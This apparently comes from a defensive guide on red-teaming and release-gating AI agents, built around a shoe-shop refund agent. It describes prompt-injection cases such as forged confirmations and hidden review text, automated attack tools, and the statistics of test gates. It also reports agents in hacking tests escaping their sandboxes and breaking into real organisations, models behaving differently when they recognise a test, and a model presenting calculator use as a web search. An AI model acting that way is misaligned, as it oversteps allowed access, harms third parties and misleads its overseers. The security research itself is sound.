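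Cosandal and colleagues also find that a defender splitting a fixed budget between finding and fixing flaws should make the discovery rate equal to the spare repair capacity. Suppose flaws arrive at a rate of 0.3 a day and the budget buys a total rate of 0.7. The best split is 0.5 for repair, which leaves 0.2 spare, and 0.2 for discovery. Discovery and repair then take 5 days each, for a window of 10 days. Moving 0.1 from repair to discovery shortens discovery to 3.3 days but lengthens repair to 10, so the window grows to 13.3 days. The calculation assumes that a unit of discovery costs the same as a unit of repair, which is rarely true, but it shows why a company with a repair backlog shouldn't put additional money into testing.

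A team may not know its repair capacity, especially if the same people also build features. Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026), in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, inferred repair capacity from the dates on which flaws were found and fixed. Their estimates of the resources at work were 91–96% accurate. They first split the record into busy and quiet periods, because an average over several years hides periods when the backlog grew.

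### Measuring windows when some flaws never close

Most teams report a mean time to fix. This average has a serious defect because it leaves out flaws that are still open.

Suppose a team has logged ten severe findings. It fixed six of them, after 5, 8, 12, 20, 30 and 45 days. The other four are still open after 15, 60, 120 and 200 days. The mean time to fix is 20 days. If the team now fixes the 200-day-old flaw, the mean rises to about 46 days. Fixing the oldest flaw makes the team's record look worse, so a manager with a target to meet might prefer to leave it open.

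A survival curve avoids this. It shows the estimated share of findings still open at each age, and uses the unfixed ones for as long as the team has observed them. The usual method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. Each time a fix occurs, it multiplies the previous share by the fraction of findings that remained open:

| Age in days | Open findings the team has observed to this age | Fixed | Estimated share still open |
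|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 12 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 20 | 6 | 1 | 58% |
| 30 | 5 | 1 | 47% |
| 45 | 4 | 1 | 35% |

The 15-day-old finding drops out of the count between the third and fourth rows because nobody knows yet whether it will still be open at 20 days. The half-life is the age at which the curve reaches 50% or below, here 30 days. *Original Sin of npm* (2026), a study of flaws in JavaScript packages, explains that this median is less sensitive than a mean to extreme and unfinished cases. Fixing the 200-day-old flaw, for example, wouldn't change the half-life. The estimator assumes that open findings are otherwise like fixed ones of the same age, so if a team has given up on some of them without saying so, the curve will make its fixes look faster than they are.

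The median and mean can differ greatly in real data. Critical issues in Stucke's Apache sample stayed open for a median of 17 days and a mean of 265. A manager who saw only one of these figures would not know that most critical issues close within weeks while a minority stay open for years.

A half-life can also mislead if people assume that flaws are fixed at a constant rate. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) cites older data from almost 300 companies, which took a median of 100 days to fix a flaw. At a constant rate they would have fixed 75% within 200 days, but it took them 392. Sometimes there is no half-life to report. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023) followed flaws in Java libraries as they spread to other libraries that used them. For 59% of the flaws, at least half of the affected libraries' latest versions were still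 vulnerable when the study ended, and only 9% of the flaws were gone from all of them. In cases like this, only the whole curve summarizes the data accurately.

An average repair time also doesn't show how often fixes are released. In *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model*, Omelchenko (2026) compares hypothetical companies whose fixes all take an average of 30 days to reach users. In his model, releasing fixes every two months instead of continuously reduces the attacker pressure a company can withstand by about 17%. Monthly releases reduce it by about 5%, and fortnightly releases by about 1%. He also advises measuring emergency and routine fixes separately, because a combined average doesn't accurately describe either.

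Detection delay is harder to measure than repair time because a team can list its unfixed findings but not its undiscovered flaws. A survival curve of past detection delays includes only flaws that somebody eventually found, so it will underestimate the delay. Public records are little help because, as Bonhomme and Dulaunoy note, they give the affected versions but not the date a flaw was introduced. A developer that keeps old versions can do better by replaying a successful attack on each one to see when it first worked, though this may be impossible if the model supplier has withdrawn the old model.

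Schwartau's talk suggests the more direct method of injecting hostile test code and timing how long the defences take to detect it. A team could adapt this by planting a few known flaws in a test copy of its product, without telling the testers, and counting how many each round of tests finds. The team could then replace the assumed values of p with measured ones, though these would reveal little about kinds of flaw that nobody had thought to plant.

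## What can adversarial tests in every sprint catch?

Tests that run in every sprint are good at catching flaws the team has seen before and similar ones. The chance that one test finds a given flaw, p, depends on which attacks the team has stored, how often it runs each one and how accurately it judges the results. The delay calculations used assumed values for p.

### From a successful attack to a release gate

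The *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* divides the work into exploration and consolidation. During exploration, testers or automated tools look for inputs that make the system break its rules. During consolidation, the team turns some of the successful attacks into permanent tests. At the shoe shop, the forged warehouse confirmation that a tester found on 14 April might go through these steps:

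1. Triage: an engineer checks that the refund really was improper, rates its severity and looks for a stored case that already covers it.
2. Reproduction: the engineer saves everything needed to repeat the attack, including the email, the test customer's order, the versions of the model and system prompt, and the date in the prompt. The case also needs a pass condition. "No refund unless the warehouse has a record of the parcel" works better than an expected reply, because the agent can word a correct refusal in many ways.
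3. Checking the case: it should fail on the flawed version and pass on the repaired one. A case that passes on both can't detect the flaw's return.
4. Storage: the case joins the regression suite with a few variations, such as a forged confirmation from a courier.
5. Replay: the build pipeline runs the suite after each change.
6. Decision: the release gate passes or stops the version.

The framework runs the suite automatically after any change to the model, its supplier, the prompt templates or the ranking of retrieved documents, and after major updates to the documents. It also suggests matching the amount of testing to the size of the change. A new supplier might require the whole suite and a red-team exercise, while a minor prompt edit might require only part of the suite. But the shop's refund flaw came from a single added sentence, so the length of an edit is a poor guide to how much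 testing it needs. It would be safer to decide based on whether the edit changes what the agent may do or whose claims it accepts.

A gate also needs rules agreed in advance. The framework calls for thresholds tied to actions, such as blocking the release or asking for further review, and for named people to design, run and review the tests. Without these rules, the team will have to argue about each failure on release day, when most people want to ship. The framework doesn't propose any thresholds of its own, and its author had not yet evaluated it across several organisations.

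A suite built only from past attacks can leave some of the product's rules untested. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, Song (2026) gives each rule a permanent identifier and links every test to the rules it checks, so a program can list the rules that have no test. The shop might discover that it has thirty cases about refunds and none about revealing another customer's address. Song illustrates the method with two worked examples but reports no controlled experiment measuring how many flaws it prevents.

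### Replaying old attacks and searching for new ones

Replaying the suite tests only known attacks, while a search generates new ones, usually with a second AI model, and bases each new attempt on earlier results.

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool from Microsoft Research. In each round, the tool picks a category of risk, one model writes a test, the target system answers or acts, and another model judges the result. Early rounds cover every category, and later rounds concentrate on those that have produced failures. For every target that had a baseline, the search found more failures than replaying the fixed starting cases did.

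Because the search concentrates on weak spots, its failure rate doesn't estimate how often users would encounter a failure, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The rate is also a poor number to compare with a gate's threshold, because a better search tool would raise it even if the agent hadn't changed. The shop could instead send the search's findings to triage, hold the release if an engineer confirms a severe one, and use the suite to compare versions.

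In *REPRO*, a fresh search took a mean of 161 queries per behaviour across 211 behaviours, with a maximum of 5,589. The median was 24, which makes a fresh search look as if it needs few more queries than a replay. However, 24 is the usual size of the first batch of attacks, so the median shows that the first batch normally contained a success. In most runs that batch could include up to eight attacks saved from earlier successes. If the shop wanted to test 40 behaviours, it should plan for about 6,400 queries, based on the mean, rather than the 960 suggested by the median, because the difficult behaviours use most of the queries.

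A limit on each search makes its cost more predictable. REPRO succeeded on all 50 behaviours it tested against GPT-4o-mini and on 49 of 50 against Llama-3.3-70B, with no saved attacks to start from and at most 100 rounds after the first batch, or roughly 2,100 queries. If a search like this fails on a behaviour, the team should record only that it failed within that limit.

REPRO sends single messages to a model through its supplier's standard interface. It doesn't test instructions hidden in documents or attacks spread over several messages. The experiments also ran without the extra filters that finished products often have. For the shoe shop, it would cover a customer who asks for something forbidden in one email, but not a product review with hidden instructions.

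### Judging whether an attack succeeded

A person or a program has to decide whether each attack worked. The most reliable method is a fixed rule about what the agent did. The shop can check the test refund tool's log to see whether the tool issued a refund. For leaks, the regulated-software framework suggests planting fictitious names and addresses in the test data and searching the replies for them.

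Rules that check wording are less reliable. Eric (2026), in *第二週回顧* ("Week Two Review"), ran ten kinds of attack five times each on a document summariser. In one run the model refused but quoted the attacker's marker text in its refusal. A rule that searched for the marker would have counted this as a successful attack. Such rules can also easily miss a real leak, for example if an agent reveals an address in slightly different words from those in the records.

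Many harmful replies have no fixed wording or log entry to check, so teams use another AI model as the judge. In REPRO's tests, three judge models gave the same verdict on 80% of 365 replies. When the tool's own judge disagreed with GPT-4, GPT-4 judged the attack more successful in 54 of 60 cases. Changing the judge can therefore change whether a product meets a threshold, even if the product itself hasn't changed. A team that upgrades its judge should rescore some old replies before comparing new results with old ones.

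People can settle unclear cases, but they are too slow to read every reply at every code change. They can read all the severe failures and a random sample of the passes. The sample matters because nobody complains about a failure the judge missed. When the judge can't decide a case, Song counts it as a failure if it concerns a safety rule.

Even small judging errors have a large effect when real failures are rare. Suppose an agent fails 0.5% of trials. The judge catches 90% of these failures but also wrongly fails 1% of safe replies. The reported failure rate is:

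0.9 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 99.5% = 1.4%

More than two thirds of the reported failures are false alarms. Missed failures increase the number of trials needed. If the true failure rate is 1% and the judge misses 30% of failures, the team needs 427 trials to have a 95% chance of recording at least one failure, compared with 299 with a perfect judge.

A judge's errors matter more when the search stops at its first apparent success. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless replies, a search against a safe target has a 21% chance of a false success within 24 attempts and an 80% chance within 161. REPRO has this weakness because the same judge decides when to stop and determines the final success rate. That judge was stricter than the alternatives in most disagreements, so a greatly inflated success rate is less likely, but nobody has checked the results with a judge that wasn't used in the search.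 A development team can deal with this by having a person read each reported success before recording it as a severe finding.

### How many trials a gate needs

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing at least one success in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To make that chance at least 95%, the team needs:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate | Trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
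|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If n trials produce no failures, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. For 200 clean trials, the limit is about 1.5%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this kind of calculation to work out which claims a clean result can support. A set of 520 prompts is enough to test for a 1% failure rate. It is nearly useless for a 0.1% rate, because a clean result would be only slightly more likely from a product that fails 0.05% of the time than from one that fails 0.1% of the time.

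Better attacks can make up for fewer trials. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerously weak system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If one campaign fails, the odds that the system is weak fall to a ninth of what they were. It would take about 4,400 trials without a failure to get the same evidence from ordinary prompts, if the weak system fails on 0.1% of them and the acceptable one on 0.05%. But an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both systems provides no evidence about which one the team has.

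All these figures depend on the trials being independent. If the shop runs one email 299 times, it learns about that email. If it runs 299 rewordings of the same trick, it learns about the trick. A standard correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. For n trials in groups of m, with a correlation of r between results in the same group, the effective number of trials is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

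If 300 trials consist of 30 groups of ten rewordings, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent trials is about 55. That isn't quite enough to look for a 5% failure rate, let alone 1%.

Trials can also affect one another. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to trick an assistant into revealing a secret file by email. The assistant received more than 6,000 emails and never leaked the file. These were not independent trials, so the rule of three can't be used to put the failure rate below 0.05%. The assistant read emails in batches, and a few obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more suspicious of the rest. After about 500 emails, it also wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. Irarrázaval changed the set-up so that the assistant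 handled each email in a fresh context. A regression suite should also run each trial in a fresh context.

### Thresholds and comparisons with the previous version

A gate that allows no failures can block a good release by chance. Suppose the shop tolerates a 0.5% rate of some minor failure, such as a rude reply to a provocative email, and its new version fails at exactly that rate. If the gate allows no failures in 200 trials, the version's chance of passing is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%, so the gate blocks 63% of such releases. Even when a version passes, the shop can't be confident that its failure rate is below 0.5%, because 200 trials without a failure only justify confidence that the rate is below 1.5%.

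Developers who know that a gate often fails for no reason will be tempted to rerun it. With up to three attempts, a version that fails 0.5% of trials passes the gate 75% of the time instead of 37%, but a version that fails 1% of trials also passes more often, 35% of the time instead of 13%. If the team allows reruns, it should add the new trials to the old ones and judge the total.

Adding cases to the suite causes a similar problem. If the shop adds cases until the suite has 600 trials, each with the same 0.5% chance of failing, the perfect-score gate blocks 95% of releases, even though the agent is no less safe than before.

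One remedy is to allow a few failures:

| Rule | Share of releases blocked when the true rate is 0.5% | Share that pass when the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 200 trials | 63% | 2% |
| Up to 3 failures in 200 trials | 2% | 43% |
| Up to 9 failures in 1,000 trials | 3% | 0.5% |

With 200 trials, the shop can reduce false alarms only by letting more bad releases through, but with 1,000 it can keep both error rates low. Even then, a version with a 1% failure rate, twice the tolerated level, would pass nearly half the time. The shop has to decide how large a difference it cares about before choosing how many trials to run.

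*AgentAssay (2026)* adds a third verdict, "inconclusive". Suppose an agent must pass at least 85% of trials and passes 90 out of 100. The 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate runs from 82.6% to about 94.5%. Since the interval includes 85%, the verdict is inconclusive. The same 90% score on 200 trials would be just enough for a pass. A pipeline could therefore start with few trials and add more only for inconclusive cases, provided it accounts for the extra chance of error from checking results repeatedly.

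Percentage thresholds are dangerous for attacks that someone can easily repeat. If a trick gets an improper refund 0.5% of the time and attempts are unlimited, a thief who sends 139 emails has an even chance of getting at least one refund. For severe failures, the shop should treat any confirmed success as a reason to stop the release and rely on fixed limits in the refund tool rather than on the model's low failure rate.

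Severe failures also need their own gate because an average can hide them. Song gives the example of a release that raises an agent's overall accuracy from 86% to 91% but adds a 4% regression on a compliance rule, such as the ban on leaking personal data. A gate based only on overall accuracy would approve this release. Song's method runs each scenario several times and requires every run of a safety scenario to pass. Repetition catches frequent failures better than rare ones. Five runs have a 41% chance of catching a scenario that fails 10% of the time and a 5% chance of catching one that fails 1% of the time.

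Comparison with the previous version can show whether a change made things worse, even if nobody knows what failure rate is acceptable. Song recommends paired tests, in which both versions face the same cases. Suppose the shop runs 300 cases on each version:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 280 | 12 |
| Old version fails | 2 | 6 |

The 286 cases with the same result on both versions don't show which version is easier to attack. If the change had no effect, each of the other 14 would be equally likely to fail on either version. The chance of at least 12 failing on the new version would then be about 0.6%, so the change probably made the agent easier to attack. Comparing only the totals, 8 failures with 18, would give weaker evidence, because the corresponding chance would be about 2%.

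Comparing each release only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline, because each step may be too small to detect. The shop can guard against this by also comparing each release with a fixed older version, as long as its supplier still offers the old model.

### The PIPETTE study

Adding more attacks to a suite doesn't necessarily make it broader. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study of this problem, published in November 2026 by researchers from three universities: KTH in Sweden, Waterloo in Canada and Zhejiang in China. They compared two automated tools for finding prompt injections, one from *PISmith (2026)* and the other, RL-Hammer, from *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails (2025)*. Both tools use reinforcement learning to train an attacker model, rewarding it when an attack works.

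The researchers ran each tool against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks not used to retrain either copy.

| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks hijacked | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Hijack rate after retraining, for the worst of three new attacks | 47.5% | 27.5% |

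PISmith hijacked twice as many tasks and collected far more working attacks, which made it the better attacker by the usual measures, but the model trained on its attacks was easier to hijack.

The final test used only 40 tasks, so the difference is between 19 hijacked tasks and 11. If the two models were equally vulnerable and the results were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. But the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried, which makes a fluke less likely. They chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had worked on them before the training, so the hijack rates describe known weak spots rather than ordinary use.

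The researchers attribute at least part of the gap to the tools reusing the same few tricks. Once an attacker model finds an attack that works, it earns more reward by repeating it than by looking for another. Both tools had checks to encourage variety, but the checks measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already found that their attacker could satisfy its check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. By the researchers' own measure, both collections of attacks stopped gaining much variety early in training.

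They then built PIPETTE, which sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for a technique it hasn't used before. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. On a public set of agent tasks, standard attacks succeeded against the trained agents less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that could rewrite their attempts about 250 times still hijacked up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% before training, so it hadn't become safer by refusing ordinary tasks. Because PIPETTE changes both the attacks and what the agent learns to do, these results don't show how much of the improvement came from using more diverse attacks.

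Other tools show the same concentration. In *Agent Against Agent* (2026), two of the seven attack strategies that a tool discovered supplied about 80% of its stored examples. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an experiment in which a search that kept using what had worked succeeded in 45.5% of attempts but found only 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that kept exploring succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. It also describes a case in which training on attacks from just two templates raised a model's hijack rate on an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

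Most of this evidence concerns attacks used as training data, whereas a regression suite normally only tests a product. The lesson still applies because adding reworded attacks to a suite doesn't help it catch the kinds of failure it already misses. A suite of 7,000 stored attacks that use only four techniques is expensive to run and, for many purposes, equivalent to four tests.

Damianakis and Psounis propose reporting technique coverage alongside the attack success rate. They count the techniques on a published list that produced at least one successful attack. That suits a comparison of attack tools, but the shop would also need to count the techniques it has tried without success. Otherwise, a well-defended agent would appear to have had hardly any testing. The shop could then remove most of the rewordings from its suite, keep a few for each technique and use the saved queries on techniques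 it hasn't tried. The list will go out of date, so somebody has to keep adding to it.

### What sprint tests find and miss

Sprint tests work best when an old flaw returns. Suppose that in June a developer tidies up the system prompt and changes how the refund tool looks up parcels, accidentally removing April's repair. The stored case fails within minutes, and the failure report goes to the developer, who still remembers why they made the edit and can undo it before any customer sees the new version. If the flaw were instead found in a September engagement, someone would first have to work out which of several hundred changes had caused it.

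They can also catch new examples of familiar kinds of attack. A suite with forged confirmations from a warehouse and a courier has a fair chance of revealing that the agent also accepts forged messages from a bank. Variations are useful here if they differ in what the agent has to accept as true, not only in wording. The forged-confirmation flaw of 2 March would have been easy to catch if the shop had already had one test about forged documents.

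New kinds of attack are much harder to catch, as Mitra's replays against Gemma 3 showed. A clean score on a well-known public test may reveal little, since OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the robustness tests in common use. A search can find attacks that a replay would miss, but only those that its attacker model can generate and its judge can detect.

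Long interactions are difficult to test because the number of possible conversations grows so quickly. If a customer has 20 plausible things to say at each of ten turns, there are about ten trillion conversations. Each test also takes ten replies from the model instead of one, so 1,000 queries cover only 100 conversations. Starting every trial in a fresh context keeps the trials independent, but it also hides any flaw that appears only after the agent has built up a memory, such as acting on a false note that an attacker got it to save a week earlier.

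Some flaws appear only when the whole product is tested. To keep sprint tests fast and harmless, developers often replace the real tools with simple imitations. An imitation refund tool might record the request and return "paid", while the real one might pay twice if the connection drops and the agent tries again, or accept someone else's order number. Because the agent could pass every sprint test and still lose money through such flaws, developers have reason to attack the assembled product in staging as well.

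## What do checks in a staging environment add, and how can they go wrong?

A staging check can find flaws that arise only when the parts of a product work together. Its results can be misleading if the staging copy differs from the live product. The copy also needs to stay separate from real customers and outside systems. In July and August 2026, two leading AI companies, a testing firm and a government institute all disclosed tests in which AI agents had acted on real systems.

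### Flaws between the parts

The shoe shop's order-lookup tool can work correctly and still be unsafe when the agent uses it. On the shop's website, customers log in and see only their own orders. The agent uses a single staff account that can open every order. The tool passes its own test, and the model passes a test with an imitation tool that holds only one order. The flaw appears when the model and the real tool are tested together and a customer asks about somebody else's order.

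Filters can fail because of the order they run in. Suppose the incoming filter screens the text of each email, and a later program turns attached pictures into text for the model. Neither program has a bug, but nothing screens the words in the pictures.

Two filters in a row can also protect less than they seem to. If each misses 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both. But if both look for the same suspicious phrases, they miss the same attacks, and nearly 10% could get through. The team has to run attacks through both filters together to measure how many get past.

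When an agent uses retrieved documents or stored memory, weeks can pass between an attack and the harm it does. For example, someone posts a product review with hidden instructions, and an overnight job adds it to the search index. The instructions have no effect until a customer asks about shoe sizing and the agent retrieves the review. A false note in the agent's memory can go unused for just as long. In staging, the shop can test for these delayed attacks by running the indexing job, keeping the agent's memory between emails and moving the clock forward a week.

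Actions also have consequences outside the conversation. If the agent cancels an order for shoes just after the warehouse has packed them, the customer may get both the shoes and a refund.

### A staging check from start to finish

Suppose the shop wants to know whether a hostile review could make the agent leak customer data. A tester creates two customers, Ana and Ben, gives each an invented address that appears nowhere else, and places an order for Ben. The tester then posts a review of a running shoe with hidden text that asks for Ben's address, and runs the normal indexing job so that the review reaches the agent as a real one would. Ana emails to ask whether the shoes run small. The log might look like this:

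| Logged action | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent opens Ana's email | Expected |
| The agent searches the reviews and retrieves the planted one | Expected, and confirms that the attack reached the model |
| The agent opens Ben's order | Failure: Ana's question gave it no reason to |
| The outgoing filter removes Ben's address from the draft reply | The filter worked |
| The agent tells Ana that the shoes are true to size | Harmless |

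A rule that checked only the reply would pass this run, so the shop's rule should list what the agent may do for a question like Ana's: read her email, search the reviews and send one reply to her address. Any other action fails the run, even if a filter hides the result, because a different attack might get the address past the filter. The tester also compares the test database before and after the run, in case a tool changed something without logging it.

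The run doesn't count if the agent never retrieved the planted review. The agent also has to answer Ana properly in a matching run without the planted review, since otherwise an agent that refused every question would get a perfect score. The tester then resets the data and repeats both runs several times, because the model's behaviour varies.

Hostile content can also go in many other places. In the scenarios OpenAI uses to train its attack model, the attacker might control part of a file, a banner on a webpage, the body of an email or the output of a tool. The shop's tool output includes tracking messages from couriers, and developers can easily forget that these come from outsiders.

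### Differences between staging and production

Passing a test in staging can be misleading if the agent's account there can open only test orders. An attempt to read another customer's order would then fail in staging but succeed in production. The data may also differ, since staging might hold 50 tidy reviews while production has 40,000 in several languages. Live traffic is harder to copy. Staging usually handles one email at a time, but on a busy Monday in production the incoming filter may respond too slowly. If the developers wrote the software to carry on without the filter, emails will then reach the model unscreened.

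A mismatch in model version is easier to catch. If staging uses a fixed version while production uses the newest, a script can compare the two before each check and stop if they differ.

Differences from production can also make a product look worse than it is. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a test of how often a model tries to break into surrounding systems during a hacking exercise. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production system prompt and harness, the software that runs a model and its tools. A team that tests a model without its production prompt and harness may therefore spend weeks on failures that customers would rarely see.

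Another problem is that models can often recognise a test, and may then behave better than they would with real customers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. In staging, a customer called "Test User 1" would be a similar clue.

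An agent's remark that the money wasn't real does not, however, excuse a failure in staging. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an Anthropic model in simulated versions of an incident described below. The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

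### The vending-machine trial

An AI agent from Andon Labs runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. In July 2026, OpenAI described how its automated attack model, GPT-Red, had attacked this agent. GPT-Red first practised on a simulated agent that closely matched the live one. It had a description of the system, and could send attacks and see which tools the simulated agent called in response.

GPT-Red then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

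This is good evidence that a close copy can reveal real failures, though it comes from one machine and three goals. OpenAI doesn't report how many attacks worked in the simulation but failed on the live agent, so the trial doesn't show how often a staging failure is a false alarm. It also doesn't show how far to trust a clean result, because the simulated agent was vulnerable.

The $0.50 price was the lowest the system allowed, so the fixed limit held, but it was far too low to protect an expensive item. A staging check that added up the money lost, as well as recording whether the limit held, would have exposed this.

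### Replaying real conversations

A team can test a new version on past conversations instead of inventing test customers. Williams and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model wrote the next reply, and an AI judge checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same judge on live conversations to see whether the test had correctly predicted the model's behaviour.

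The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only forbidden content, such as sexual material. For changes of that size in this category, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, that would mean a forecast of about 15 or 7.

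For GPT-5.4, the only release with forecasts fixed before anyone looked at the results, replay worked about as well overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay did better on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially, and changes of that size are what a team most needs to know about before release.

Replay's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the replay environment and production. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Users' conversations had also changed since the previous release,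 but that caused much smaller errors.

Replay is harder with agents because a replayed conversation also needs results from the tools. If the shop connected the real tools, the agent might pay old refunds a second time. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving the new model the tool results recorded the first time and checking whether it reaches the same conclusion. This fails if the new model opens an order that the old one never looked at, because there is no recorded result for it.

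Williams and colleagues filled such gaps with a second AI model that simulates the tools. They gave it the original conversation, the relevant code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then tried to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. It picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra material, and 49.5% of the time, about chance, when the simulator had all of it. The judge and the simulator both used GPT-5.4, so another judge might find differences that this one missed.

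Replay also does little to catch attacks that nobody has tried yet. Even for ordinary failures, the shop may not have enough emails. If one email in 10,000 triggers a failure and the shop replays 10,000, there is a 37% chance that it will miss the failure. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and continues to use red-teaming for rare, severe risks. The shop should test for such risks with planted attacks. It also needs to replace customers' addresses before copying emails into staging, or one wrong setting could send the test replies to those customers.

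### Releasing to a few customers first

In a gradual rollout, a company gives the new version to a small share of customers and raises the share if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the shop gets 2,000 emails a day and one in 1,000 triggers an improper refund, which takes a week to show up in the accounts. A full release would produce about 14 improper refunds in that time. A release to 5% of emails would probably produce one or none.

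Evidence accumulates more slowly with less traffic. The shop needs about 3,000 emails to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure, which takes a day and a half at full traffic but a month at 5%. The flaw has also reached users by then, so the detection delay has begun.

A gradual rollout limits harm from accidents better than harm from attacks. If the shop assigns each email to a version at random, a thief who sends 14 emails has an even chance of reaching the new version at least once. Assigning each account to one version is safer, but a thief can open more accounts.

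Evidence on how well gradual rollouts catch severe flaws in AI products is hard to find. Williams and colleagues measured misbehaviour after full releases, not partial ones. They found that the rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though changes to system prompts during the period may explain some of this. A company that compares this week's new version with last week's old one could therefore mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the release. It should compare both versions over the same days.

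### Tests that reached real systems

The incidents disclosed in July and August 2026 happened in hacking tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated network or program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AI companies use these tests to measure how dangerous a model could be, and switch off some safeguards to do so. A shoe shop has no need to run them, but its staging environment can fail for some of the same reasons.

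OpenAI ran its tests in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could reach an in-house service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used it to get online.

People noticed early signs but didn't stop the tests. OpenAI's technical report dates the first successful escape to 26 May, and an internal team saw some of the activity around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test, but the on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to stop. After the service crashed on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were online again the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI stopped the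 tests after another alert on 19 July and connected them to the Hugging Face break-in the next day.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

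OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In six of them, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. All six runs took place in environments from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

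The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them all on 24 July. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. The first search also missed some runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

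Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that one cause was a company name its engineers had invented for a test without realising that it matched a real website. Models from several customers, including OpenAI, attacked that site, so the companies' separate disclosures partly describe the same mistake. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in. They were also hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design.

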